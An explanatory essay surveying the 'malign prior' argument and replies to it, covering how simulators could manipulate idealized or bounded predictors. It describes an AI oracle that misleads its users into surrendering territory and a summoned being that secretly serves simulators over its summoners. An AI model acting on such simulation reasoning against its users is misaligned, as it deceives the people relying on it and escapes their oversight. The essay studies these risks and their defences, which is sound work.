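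The substitute has its own problem. If it works by running programs, including the manipulators' program, then the manipulators' universe contains a simulation of the users' universe, which contains the procedure, which runs the manipulators' universe again, and so on. Each copy runs slower than the one around it because computation also goes to unrelated galaxies. If each copy is a thousand times slower (an invented figure), then at step 10^15 of their history the manipulators have only seen the copy reach step 10^12. By the time they see the procedure read its output from their world, the moment it reads is far in their past, and they can't change it.

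They might skip ahead by reasoning about the users instead of simulating them. The critic thought this could work for finding the output channel, since a procedure that has read one channel will probably read it again. Deciding what to print would be much harder, because they would have to predict the users' world over an enormous stretch of time.

People who need answers also prefer programs that run fast. A program that computes a universe may be short, so the universal prior gives it weight, but it is extremely slow, so a practical procedure mostly doesn't. The critic concluded that manipulators can't understand the prior well enough to use their influence over it, and can't influence the practical procedures they can understand.

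Both difficulties come from a more general one. If someone who is an item in a search can work out its result well enough to steer it, the search seems unnecessary, since one could just ask that person. Christiano's argument therefore needs a gap between the power required to use a prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. The critic allowed that such a gap might exist but had never seen anyone show that it does.

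The point about uncomputable universes is weaker in the sealed-room case. One commenter imagined an ordinary universe in which an app that computes ideal forecasts one day appears on people's phones. Nothing uncomputable happens there until someone opens the app. Manipulators could simulate everything up to that moment, including the sensor's data and the decision that depends on the next bit. They couldn't compute the forecast, but they would know which way their output pushes it. They couldn't simulate that universe's later history, because it would depend on how people acted on the forecasts.

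### How big a gap?

The main reply in the thread was that gaps of this kind are common, because algorithms of very different efficiency can solve the same problem. One computer may add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, which takes nearly a million additions. A much slower computer can finish sooner by using the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes only three operations. Manipulators with far less computing power than the predictor might likewise know what it will conclude.

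The same commenter described ten experts who advise a government. One of them can guess which signs of competence the officials will look for, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. Someone else objected that the other nine can do this too, so an expert can steer the outcome only by being much better at it than they are. That limits what one expert can achieve, but it doesn't protect the government from all ten.

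The reply concedes that a predictor which made the best possible use of its computing power would not have this problem, because no program inside it could do better than the alternatives. The argument therefore depends on the predictor wasting computing power, and a predictor that simply runs every program wastes nearly all of it.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to treat the manipulators as if they could compute the prior exactly. The defender accepted this idealisation because theorists often solve an ideal case and correct for the differences later. The critic answered that this is safe only if small departures from the ideal have small effects. Air flowing past a wing, for example, behaves unusually only in a very thin layer next to the surface, but a theory that omits this layer gives badly wrong answers about how the air and the wing affect each other.

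The critic suspected that the prior is like the wing. If the manipulators could compute it exactly, the circularity would end after one step, because the prior inside their world would be the same as the one outside. If they can only approximate it, their approximation contains manipulators who use a cruder one, which contains others who use a still cruder one, and so on. Nobody had shown that the errors stay small at every level.

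The defender thought that crude models at the deeper levels often do little harm. A chess program has to consider how its opponent expects it to reply, yet it can play well while treating the most distant moves as random. The defender offered this as a reason to start from the ideal case, but didn't claim that it settled the matter. The comparison seems fair for a single decisive bit, because manipulators who want a 1 will print a 1 at every level, however poor their model of the level below. The comparison is less reassuring when manipulators have to judge whether the effort is worthwhile, because errors about the size of the effect could grow from level to level.

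### What a time limit removes

A predictor that someone could run has to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. In a comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a reader proposed giving equal weight to every program of N bits and dropping any that runs for more than T steps. Simpler programs still get more total weight because, if N is 100, one can pad a 60-bit program to full length in 2^40 ways.

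If N is 100, there are about 10^30 programs, and the predictor may take up to 10^30 times as many steps as any one of them. Each program has at most T steps, some of which are needed to produce the manipulators, so manipulators inside it can't simulate the predictor by brute force. They can influence the predictor only if they can understand it in far fewer steps than it takes to run.

Unless T is huge, the limit removes both manipulators who live in a fully computed universe and the intended program, if that program computes our physics in full. As another commenter on the same post remarked, our universe is extremely wasteful of computation, so the programs that remain won't look much like scientific theories. They will be programs that predict well and run fast, and one of them might be a compact forecasting system with its own goals.

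The two commenters disagreed about whether the predictor's guarantee solves that problem. The guarantee does carry over to the fast programs in the mixture, and the first commenter thought this was enough. The second pointed out that it still limits only the total error, so a program with goals can wait and lie when it matters, and said a post explaining why the guarantee rules this out might be worth $400. The second commenter seems right about the guarantee.

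As the time limit T increases, the manipulators' influence appears suddenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that their program is 10 bits shorter than the best honest one but needs 10^40 steps, while the honest one needs 10^12. Their false answer then has a probability of zero if T is 10^39 steps and 99.9 per cent if T is 10^40. A commenter in the 2024 thread noted that such programs contribute exactly nothing to any approximation we could run, but that someone with vastly more computing power would be exposed to them.

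A prior that penalized running time could reverse the ranking of these two programs. If the penalty were one bit for every doubling of running time, the manipulators' program would lose about 133 bits for its 10^40 steps, and the other program would lose about 40 bits for its 10^12 steps. The manipulators would go from 10 bits ahead to 83 bits behind.

The manipulators must also know which approximation the users chose. Putnam's construction shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, which a different predictor may learn. Two approximations can therefore disagree forever, unlike two versions of the ideal prior. Manipulators who model the wrong approximation may not know whether the one in use includes their own program.

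If the users rely on a predictor with a strict time limit, the critic's objection is therefore strong against the manipulators Christiano originally described, whose universe runs from its simplest laws for billions of years. It is weaker against small, fast reasoners, though nobody has shown that those would want to influence anything. It also doesn't apply to a predictor that reasons about slow programs without running them.

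### Predictors that contain one another

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. One might try to let the programs in the universal prior compute that prior by giving each of them an oracle for it. But programs with an oracle can do more than ordinary programs, so they need a new prior, which the oracle can't compute. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that a stronger oracle makes the old predictor computable but also creates new hypotheses, and the best predictor for those can't be computed even with that oracle.

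Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to avoid the endless regress a year before Christiano published his argument about the prior. Their oracle answers questions such as "is the probability that program M prints 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

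The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all such programs. They suggested that a version of Solomonoff's predictor with such an oracle could predict a world that contains the predictor itself.

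Suppose, for example, that manipulators have 99.9 per cent of the weight, the intended program prints 0, and the manipulators can ask the oracle about the forecast before they print.

| The manipulators' rule | Probabilities of a 1 that are consistent with it |
|---|---|
| Print 1 whatever the forecast is | 99.9% |
| Print 1 only if the forecast for a 1 is below 50% | 50% |
| Print 1 only if the forecast for a 1 is above 50% | 0%, 50% or 99.9% |

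One commenter in the 2024 thread suspected that with a reflective oracle, manipulators could send only random noise. That happens in the middle row, where they want to prove the forecast wrong. Manipulators who simply want the machine built follow the top row, where only one forecast is consistent. The commenter also worried that if manipulators go along with the forecast, as in the bottom row, several forecasts are consistent and nothing determines which one the oracle will give. The defender replied that the oracle may still rule out most possibilities. For example, if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, 99 of the 100 bits are settled.

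Reflective oracles therefore show that a predictor can contain agents who consult that same predictor, but they don't show that such agents would have much weight. Kusum proves that any hypothesis one can compute from the reflective predictor's forecasts is already in its mixture. One of these could be a program that repeats the predictor's forecasts up to the decisive bit and then prints 1. It needs no model of the users' data, but until then it predicts exactly as well as the predictor does, so its share of the mixture doesn't grow. If it takes 100 bits to describe, it begins with a share of 2^(−100) and still has that share when it makes its false prediction. To gain weight, manipulators have to predict better than the mixture as a whole, which they can't do by copying its forecasts.

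Kusum also shows that the reflective predictor is well calibrated on every sequence, including those written by someone who can see its forecasts. For example, over the many times it puts the probability of a 1 near 70 per cent, the share of 1s approaches 70 per cent. This result concerns long runs of similar forecasts, so it does not rule out a single false forecast at a decisive bit.

The choice between consistent forecasts remains open too. In games, the consistent answers correspond to Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the oracle as selecting an equilibrium that is common knowledge among the players.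 The theory therefore assumes an agreement that users and manipulators in separate universes could reach only by guessing, since they have no way to arrange it.

The theory also doesn't give anyone a predictor they can run. A program can produce better and better guesses at what a reflective oracle would answer, but there is no way to tell when the guesses are close. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that agents modelled this way still know all the consequences of their beliefs, which no real civilisation does.

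### The loops that remain

Manipulators still have to forecast one another, because the value of trying to manipulate depends on how many rivals try. A commenter in the 2024 thread argued that they can do this without simulating anyone's thoughts. Suppose several people have to find the volume of a pyramid, and each gets different measurements. If all of them are good at geometry, each can work out who has enough information for an exact answer. Manipulators might similarly predict their rivals from the rivals' resources and position, if all of them reason well.

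This can still leave more than one answer. Suppose entering uses 6 units of a rival's resources, and the prize is worth 10 units. If one of two equal rivals enters alone, it gains 4, but if both enter and split the forecast, each expects to lose 1. One rival could enter while the other stays out, or each could enter with a probability of 80 per cent, in which case at least one enters 96 per cent of the time. The rivals' uncertainty about each other therefore does little to protect the users.

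In the other loop, which concerns trust, the users choose whether to act on a forecast instead of responding mechanically. Suppose they gain 1 by acting on an honest forecast and lose 9 by acting on a false one. Manipulators lose 1 by interfering and gain 100 if the users act on the result. The users should act only if the chance of interference is below 10 per cent, and manipulators should interfere only if the chance of the users acting is above 1 per cent. If the users always act, the manipulators always interfere. The users then stop acting, so the manipulators stop interfering, and the forecasts are safe to use again.

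Fallenstein and colleagues discuss a game with the same structure, Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither game has a stable pair of definite choices. In the only equilibrium of the example above, manipulators interfere 10 per cent of the time and users act on the forecast 1 per cent of the time. The users are fairly safe but get almost no benefit from the predictor. Users who follow the predictor without thinking about manipulators break the loop, which benefits the manipulators.

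The critic of 2024 also raised the possibility that civilisations might all leave the prior alone, so that all of them could trust it. If everyone lives in some program and uses the prior to work out which one, the manipulators are also potential victims. If they all reason alike, a civilisation that decides to manipulate others is in effect deciding that others will manipulate it. Another participant in the thread thought it more likely that nobody would rely on the prior without checking it for manipulators, because everyone knows that someone could tamper with it. The outcome the critic described depends on the same correlation that made the twins cooperate, so a reciprocity term returns here as a reason not to manipulate, though not for a civilisation that never expects to rely on the prior.

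## 2022 to 2025: predictors that infer their simulators

A predictor with a strict time limit can't run a program that computes a whole universe, but it may be able to work out what the program would print, just as engineers predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. If a capable AI system can reason this indirectly about distant civilisations, it may conclude that one of them is probably simulating it, and this belief can change its forecasts. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and David Matolcsi, a forum writer, both recast Christiano's argument to apply to such systems.

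An ideal Solomonoff predictor gives weight to the manipulators' program even if nobody has thought of them, but a limited predictor must infer that they probably exist and then guess what they want.

Suppose the predictor gives probability q to being in a simulation whose makers will choose the next bit. Let r₁ be the probability it gives to their choosing 1 when that is in fact their policy, and r₀ the probability it gives to the same thing when their policy is to choose 0. Their choice of policy then shifts the forecast by

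q × (r₁ − r₀).

For an ideal predictor that has ruled out everyone else's programs, q and r₁ − r₀ are both 1, because the manipulators' program prints whatever they decide. A limited predictor that can only guess what the manipulators want might have an r₁ of 0.6 and an r₀ of 0.5. Even if q is 99.9 per cent, they then shift the forecast by only about 10 percentage points. If r₁ equals r₀, their choice doesn't affect the forecast, so they have no reason to run the simulation, and a predictor that realised this would have less reason to believe in them.

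The difference r₁ − r₀ plays the same role as p₁ − p₀ did for Ann. The manipulators still have to model the predictor and its users, so each side now has to model the other, as in a trade. But the users have promised nothing and receive nothing.

### The summoned being

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* treats the problem largely as an oddity of one prior, and one that might not matter in practice because that prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy disagreed in a review of the post. She thinks the same attack would threaten any sufficiently powerful AI with cartesian hypotheses, which describe the AI's own stream of observations rather than a world that contains the AI.

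She explains why with a story. You wake up with no memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards who have spent thirty years on a spell to summon a being of godlike intelligence. Creatures from another realm are about to break into their world, and they want you to stop them. You strongly want to help whoever summoned you, presumably because of the spell. You soon understand this world's physics far better than the wizards do, and saving it looks easy.

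But you keep wondering why you are the summoned being, and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid in a nearby village or some water in the sea. The laws of this world don't favour any of these over the others. Yet you want a theory that explains what you observe, and what you observe depends on which of them you are.

You therefore develop what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilisations tend to want. You can't follow any one of these universes in detail, but you can estimate statistics about them all. You find that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate a world like this one. Simulators would concentrate on the one mind whose decisions they want to influence, which explains why you are the summoned being, though it does little to explain the world's laws. You conclude that the simulators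 are the ones who really summoned you, and you start doing what they want.

Kosoy also gives an alternative ending in which you work out how the simulators will later alter the world. This ending is closer to a predictor's situation because it doesn't require a desire to help anyone. A system whose only goal is to forecast its next observation will account for the alterations it expects.

The attack requires a bias towards simple explanations, a cartesian standpoint and enough reasoning power to do metacosmology. Kosoy argues that every powerful learning system needs some bias towards simplicity, so she expects the attack to work against neural networks and against priors that penalise running time. Relying on the system to be too weak for metacosmology is dangerous, because that protection disappears as the system improves. She concludes that a robust defence probably has to remove the cartesian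 standpoint.

One commenter thought the being didn't behave like a person. A human in the circle would probably become attached to the weeping wizard in front of her, and no argument about other universes would persuade the commenter to stab a family member. The commenter also couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in such an argument, because metacosmology might be the wrong thing to think about.

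Kosoy answered that we only feel this way because we don't know any metacosmology, and that we would find it much harder to dismiss if it explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain. This is a fair reply to an appeal to common sense, but nobody has derived a physical constant from the preferences of simulators, and the attack works only if metacosmology is informative about what simulators want.

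### What it costs to be somewhere

In episode 14 of his podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2022) asked Kosoy why a cartesian system should favor the simulation hypothesis so strongly. Kosoy answered that a physical theory describes quantum fields or particles but doesn't directly describe what a camera records when somebody turns it two degrees to the right. A cartesian hypothesis has to predict the recording, so it needs both the laws of physics and bridge rules, which translate the state of the universe into the bits the system receives. The laws may be short and elegant, but Kosoy expects the bridge rules for a camera or an eye to be extremely complicated.

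Simulators can make a much shorter bridge rule possible. They simulate what the AI would see on Earth and write the result into the simplest physical quantities they can control, such as their universe's equivalent of electron spins. The bridge rule then only has to specify how to read those spins from a computation of their universe. If this saves 100 bits overall, the simulation becomes 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely as the ordinary explanation.

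Christiano had made the same point about output channels. Kosoy adds that a system can be misled without running either program. It only has to compare two explanations and find that one leaves far more to chance.

The cartesian standpoint causes trouble even without simulators. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. "All pixels are black" is a very simple condition on the AI's observations, so a theory in which the laws of nature change whenever it holds is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. A cartesian system would take that theory seriously. A physicist would see nothing special about the event, and describing the same condition in terms of particles would require specifying the camera, the towel and where they are.

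If Kosoy's milkmaid considered the simulation hypothesis, she would find it less convincing than the summoned being does, because simulators have little reason to target a milkmaid. An AI and its users could therefore see the same evidence and still disagree, with the AI almost certain that it is in a simulation while the users have no good reason to think that they are.

### Looking for one's own program

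Kosoy instead proposes that the agent describe the world from the outside and then look for itself in the description. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, turns this idea into a formal decision theory. An agent is a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. An agent that knows its own source code can examine a hypothetical universe to find where that code is running and with what input. If that universe is the real one, the agent should expect to see the inputs it finds there.

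To apply this, the agent needs a test for whether a universe is running a given program. In Kosoy's example, the agent supposes first that its code returns "raise your left hand" when shown a red room, and then that it returns "raise your right hand". If the physical universe would look the same in both cases, the agent can't conclude that the universe is running its code on that input. If the universe would look completely different, it must be running the code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. If the possibilities partly overlap, the probability is in between. Kosoy and Appel call this calculation the bridge transform.

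The test only works if the agent is uncertain about what its code will return. We can't usefully ask how the world would look if 2 + 2 came to 5. Kosoy's underlying theory, infra-Bayesianism, represents this uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case.

In this framework, the true hypothesis no longer needs a long description of how to read one particular camera. Kosoy asks what a simulation hypothesis could then explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis does not. If it explains nothing more, it loses its 100-bit advantage.

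Running many simulations doesn't help the manipulators either, because it makes no difference to an agent of this kind whether a universe runs one copy of it with a certain input or 80. Kosoy defends this by questioning how copies should be counted. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it is much less clear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors runs one copy or two.

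Kosoy also conjectures, but has not proved, that such agents would agree with each other. A theorem by Robert Aumann shows, roughly, that people with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each defines its hypotheses from its own standpoint, but agents that describe the same universe from outside might. If they did, an AI could no longer become convinced of a simulation that its users had no reason to believe in.

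In the comments on Xu's post, a critic agreed that removing bridge rules would take away one of the manipulators' advantages but thought they would keep another, the anthropic update. Kosoy claimed only that their advantage would stop being astronomical. A designer could then use confidence thresholds, so that a system takes an action only if it is acceptable under every hypothesis above some minimum probability. The critic replied that this fails once manipulators have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the honest hypothesis can be at most about 30 bits less probable than theirs. Xu's estimate for the anthropic update, 30 to 40 bits, would use up that whole margin. Whether physicalism makes thresholds workable therefore depends on how much of the anthropic update remains under physicalism, which neither side calculated.

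A strange drawback of the framework is that an agent can want more of some programs to run but can't want fewer of any. The agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, because a finer description of the universe might always reveal it somewhere. Since the agent judges policies by the worst case, it gains nothing from preferring that a program not run. This seems to rule out preferences such as a person's wish for less suffering. Kosoy calls the restriction the most controversial part of the theory and says that she doesn't understand it well.

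A cartesian system might also discover physicalism on its own, since one of its hypotheses could be an agent that reasons in Kosoy's way in order to predict well. But this agent might have its own goals, so even if the users escaped the first manipulator, the agent could manipulate them instead.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a forum post of November 2025, raises a further difficulty for any theory that identifies an agent by the computation it performs. The post is about consciousness and mentions malign priors only in passing. It divides a model of the world into physics, a bridge that says what a region of space and time would observe, and a pointer to one region. It argues that a bridge based on computations takes more bits than one based on physical quantities, because it has to describe several layers of interpretation, from circuits up through machine code to applications.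 If so, Kosoy's agent might need extra bits for its bridge after all. But the post's writer doubts this argument and suspects there is a simple general account of when a physical system performs a computation. The bridge transform is one attempt at such an account. If it is right, one short definition covers all the layers, and no hypothesis has to describe them separately.

### An oracle and a war

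In November 2024 Matolcsi restated the malign prior argument without the universal prior, which he thought added little to it. In his example, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe after a decision. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of their handling of the crisis ten years later, both if they go to war and if they give in. They would almost certainly win a war, and the demands are burdensome and unjust, so by ordinary reasoning war is more likely to earn approval.

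The oracle reasons as follows.

1. It is cheap to simulate an oracle at an important moment if the simulation contains only the oracle and its observations. For every real decision of this kind there could be millions of simulated ones.
2. The oracle is therefore probably in a simulation.
3. One natural reason to run such a simulation is to influence real oracles elsewhere, which will follow the same reasoning and conclude that they are simulated too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this strategy anthropic capture.
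4. Human values seem to be unusual among civilisations, while the aliens' values are more common. The simulators probably sympathise with the aliens.
5. They will therefore show the oracle a satisfied President if it advises giving in, and a dissatisfied one if it advises war.

So the oracle reports that giving in is more likely to win approval, and the humans hand over the planets. A farmer on one of them, who is in the same position as the milkmaid, protests that nobody would simulate his whole life just to mislead an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument for him to make if he existed.

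Christiano's manipulators lose their weight as soon as the users see that a forecast was wrong. Here, the users can never check the forecast about war, because no war takes place. Kosoy had pointed out in her interview with Filan that predictions about options nobody takes can never turn out to be false. The users can check the other forecast only after ten years, when the aliens already have the territory.

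A commenter thought the oracle had made an elementary mistake in believing that it was in a simulation. Matolcsi replied that it hadn't, because most beings in the oracle's position really are in simulations. If his assumptions about simulators are right, this is correct, and the forecast comes true for nearly all the oracles that make it, failing only for the few that are not in simulations and whose users have planets to lose.

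Matolcsi brings in the universal prior only at the end. If there are infinitely many real and simulated oracles, one can't compare their numbers and has to give each case a weight instead. The universal prior gives more weight to universes, and places within them, that have short descriptions. Simulators may then need only a single simulation, rather than millions, if it is in a simple universe and at a place that is easy to specify.

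### Weighing by what is at stake

Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was to ask for a probability. If the decision is real, it settles who controls a large part of a universe, whereas a simulated decision affects only the small world the simulators have provided. People who care about the overall consequences should therefore give the real case much more weight than its probability alone would justify.

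To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose there is one real oracle and a million simulated ones. The real President has a 95 per cent chance of approving of war and a 20 per cent chance of approving of giving in. The simulated Presidents always disapprove of war and always approve of giving in. If every case counts equally, the chance of approval is about one in a million for war and almost 100 per cent for giving in. Suppose instead that a billion times as much depends on the real decision as on any simulated one, and that each case is weighted by how much depends on it. The real case then has 99.9 per cent of the total weight, and the chance of approval is about 95 per cent for war and 20 per cent for giving in. War has the higher chance of approval as long as the real decision has more than about 1.3 million times the weight of a simulated one.

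Matolcsi reasons about his own life the same way. He thinks it quite possible that he is in a brief simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky. But he wouldn't take a $100 bet that the message will appear, because he would have little use for the money if he won.

A commenter objected that this remedy doesn't avoid the original problem, because one needs a prior over worlds to calculate what is at stake in them. The objection is serious if the prior favours the simulators. If it favours them by Kosoy's 100 bits, the real decision would have to matter about 10^30 times as much as the simulated one to count equally. Matolcsi hoped that there might be an objective measure of how real each world is. The commenter thought that people partly have to choose one, as they may have to choose their ethics. In both cases, weighing by stakes helps against simulators who rely on many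 small simulations that need little compute, but much less against a prior that gives the simulators' universe too much weight.

Another suggestion in the thread was to build an oracle whose only goal is to give accurate answers to its makers in the real universe, so that its accuracy in simulations wouldn't count. This resembles Matolcsi's remedy with every simulated case given zero weight. The designers would still have to define "real" in a way the oracle couldn't reinterpret, and the thread doesn't include a definition.

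Matolcsi thinks a decision-maker should respond to simulators who offer her a fair deal, but not to those who trick her. In his view, simulators who re-create her in a tiny world have given her nothing of value, so this should not influence her. She should take it into account if they put her in a large simulation where a great deal depends on her choice, or promise her something in their own universe. He thinks his oracle was cheated when it gave up whole planets in return for one favourable observation.

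In the example above, the simulators could make each simulated decision 10,000 times as important and actually reward the inhabitants for giving in. The million simulated decisions would then matter ten times as much as the real one, and giving in would be the better policy. But measured by what the humans value, the simulators would be giving up more than this one decision is worth. The trade would make sense for the simulators only if the simulations influenced many oracles at once, or if they valued the territory more than what they gave up.

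### Can anyone tell what simulators want?

Matolcsi's oracle needs to know its simulators' values as well as that they exist. A critic in the thread objected that it can't infer those values, because the simulation hypothesis is compatible with every possible observation, so being in a simulation is no evidence about who is running it. Another commenter suggested that humanity might have won the war and be running its own simulations to counteract those of the aliens' sympathisers. Without evidence for either side, the opposing possibilities cancel, and the oracle's forecast should return to the ordinary calculation.

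Matolcsi granted that the step about alien values was speculative. But he expected a superintelligence with a lot of computing power, perhaps running simulations itself, to learn something about how values vary among civilisations, which he thought was all the argument needed. The critic objected that almost every civilisation would want more computing power, whatever its goals, so signs that somebody has a lot of it are equally strong evidence for nearly every set of values.

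A small amount of information may be enough if the users just pick the option with the higher forecast. Suppose the oracle is almost certain it is in a simulation, and thinks 51 per cent of simulators favour giving in and 49 per cent favour war. Its forecasts of approval are then 51 and 49 per cent, so the humans give in. More careful users would notice that the forecasts are nearly equal and look for other advice, as they would if rival manipulators were competing over one bit.

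Matolcsi also pointed to an outcome that all simulators might want, whatever their goals. Each would gain if humanity handed power to an AI whose job was to estimate the simulators' values and serve them, so their opposed preferences wouldn't cancel out on that question. This is a good reply to the claim that the oracle can know nothing, but it works only for decisions on which simulators' interests coincide. For an ordinary territorial dispute, the oracle still needs to know which side they would take.

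Matolcsi doesn't expect training to produce an oracle of this kind, and he doubts that the argument matters much in the near term.

### A real planet and a trillion copies

Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument because he thought the universal prior was a model of good reasoning. In his view, if the prior gave significant weight to the possibility of a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too, and the simulators would not be attacking anybody. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he partly gave up this view in 2025, after conversations with Kosoy and others at a conference.

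He attributes the problem to the universal prior having no bias towards hypotheses on which the data come from a computer or a thinking being, rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but a Solomonoff predictor doesn't have this information. Its own position therefore looks like a remarkable coincidence, and hypotheses involving simulators gain weight by explaining it.

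Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. He builds on a comparison that Wei Dai had made in reply to one of his earlier posts. Dai assumes that the two worlds have the same deterministic laws, P, but may start differently, and that Adversaria can build a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can change crucial events. Write K(y) for the length of the shortest program that produces y, and K(y | z) for its length when z is already available. The two explanations of Predictoria's observations then have these lengths:

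real planet: K(P) + K(start of Predictoria | P) + K(location of the planet | the rest)

reconstruction: K(P) + K(start of Adversaria | P) + K(location of the reconstruction | the rest)

The laws take up the same number of bits in both. If the starting conditions and the locations are also about equally easy to describe, each reconstruction gets about as much weight as the real planet. Adversaria's technology adds nothing to the length of the description, because it develops out of the starting conditions. Dai has to assume, though, that civilisations at Predictoria's stage quite often go on to run such simulations.

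A trillion reconstructions would then outweigh the real planet by a trillion to one, a lead of about 40 bits. Dai adds that the lead need not shrink as Predictoria observes more ordinary events, because Adversaria can stop each simulation soon after intervening and use the same computers to start another from an untouched copy of the latest state.

A reply under Wyeth's post denied that a trillion simulations would have a trillion times the weight of one. Whether they do depends on how the program finds its planet. If it uses coordinates, and both universes are the same size, every reconstruction has an address about as long as the real planet's, so the trillion addresses together give the simulations an advantage of about 40 bits. But there may be a shorter way to find the planet in each universe, such as describing the kind of place it is. A trillion near-identical reconstructions would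 all fit that description, and the program would need about 40 more bits to single out one of them, which would cancel the advantage.

One commenter noted that Adversaria might lie in Predictoria's own future. The two would then have the same laws and starting conditions and differ only in location. Manipulators in Adversaria could also reuse stored records of what people had fed to the predictor. If those records survived intact, the manipulators would not need to reconstruct a stranger's history bit by bit, which had seemed to be their hardest task.

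Wyeth adds that a program which predicts an intervention must specify when it happens. Only about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so moments with such short descriptions become rarer as time passes. If nothing unusual happens at any of them, the predictor should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But this could take many years, and in the meantime the possibility of intervention might influence its forecasts at important moments.

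According to Wyeth, the comparison depends largely on whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to the right sensor in Predictoria. The anthropic update gives Adversaria most of the pointer without extra bits. However, the honest explanation's disadvantage is limited, because its pointer need be only slightly longer than Adversaria's laws. Those laws produce intelligent life that fills its universe, so a program that contains them can define intelligence in a few more bits. An honest program could include the laws just for this definition, then use it to find an intelligent observer in Predictoria.

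This is close to Cohen's idea of a program that makes the anthropic update directly, and it similarly counts against an advantage of hundreds of bits. It doesn't make the users safe, because "only slightly longer" could easily mean 10 bits, which is enough to decide the forecast.

### Wyeth's obstacles

Wyeth lists what else must be true for the attack to work.

| Requirement | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
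| Adversaria has simple laws | Long laws cost it weight |
| Its laws produce intelligent life | If the program has to spell out what intelligence is, it could use those bits to point to the predictor directly |
| That life appears fairly early | A very late moment may take many bits to specify |
| Its inhabitants care strongly about other mathematical universes | Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake |
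| They have enormous computing power to spare | They must run many simulations |
| They can coordinate with rival manipulators | They can't compute the prior, so they may find it hard to reason about one another |
| Predictoria is computable, and preferably simple | Otherwise Adversaria has to simulate far more worlds to include it |
| The predictor can reason about Adversaria | A predictor inside a computable world can only do so approximately |

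The last two requirements concern the users' side, and meeting one makes the other harder to meet. Predictoria has to be simple enough for strangers to find and simulate, yet it must contain a reasoner capable of working out what those strangers want. The requirements are also not independent, so one can't simply multiply their probabilities. For example, a civilisation with vast computing power could simulate many complicated worlds.

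Wyeth compares the whole argument to one that might persuade a dualist, who thinks the mind is separate from the physical world, to believe in God. It seems unlikely that you would be a conscious being and not a rock, so perhaps a conscious being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, in which case you should do what He wants. This is much less persuasive to someone who regards thinking as a physical process, since only a thinking being could ask why it isn't a rock. A Solomonoff predictor doesn't model its own thinking as part of the physical world, and Wyeth now accepts that it would give the argument more weight than we should.

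Wyeth nevertheless guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" Even if Adversaria meets every requirement, he doesn't think it starts far ahead of other explanations, and it loses weight whenever an expected intervention fails to occur. Any robot we could build would have to approximate Solomonoff's method, and he leaves open whether the argument would apply to such a robot.

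## 2025 and 2026: whether a simulation incentive is a trade, and whether it can be refused

Matolcsi's oracle only reported what it expected to happen, so simulators could mislead it but had nothing to offer it. If an agent has goals, though, simulators can promise to reward or threaten to punish the copies of it that they run. An agent that can't tell whether it is one of those copies has a reason to obey. The original agent has the same reason, even though it is outside any simulation and will never get the reward. Such a promise or threat is a simulation incentive. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth and one of his readers argued about whether it amounts to acausal trade.

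### A fair price or a swindle

The reader opened by claiming that the universal prior is malign because it "leads to unfavorable acausal trades". If the prior gives every universe the weight it deserves, simulators in a simpler universe might offer an agent a small share of their universe in return for all of the agent's universe. That trade could be fair, since the simulators' universe matters more. But if the prior gives far too much weight to universes whose descriptions are only a few bits shorter, the agent will overvalue whatever the simulators offer, and simulators with a more sensible prior can exploit it.

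Suppose, using invented figures, that controlling all of either universe is worth 1,000 units to the agent, and that the simulators offer it 1 per cent of theirs, worth 10. If the two universes deserve equal weight, the agent should refuse to give up 1,000 units for 10. But if its prior wrongly favours the simulators' universe by 10 bits, it counts those 10 units 1,024 times over. It then values the offer at 10,240 units, which is more than the 1,000 its own universe is worth, so it gives up all of its universe.

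*malign prior arguments*, as last edited in February 2026, defines its subject as variations on an argument about Solomonoff's prior. The reader thought the weakness was much more general, because any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude probably overrates some universe with intelligent inhabitants, who can exploit the mistake.

Wyeth answered that an agent following CDT is less exposed. It will "pay rent" only to the universe it believes it is in, and it won't make deals with another universe on the grounds that the other one is more real. If the prior has misled it about where it is, experience should correct the error.

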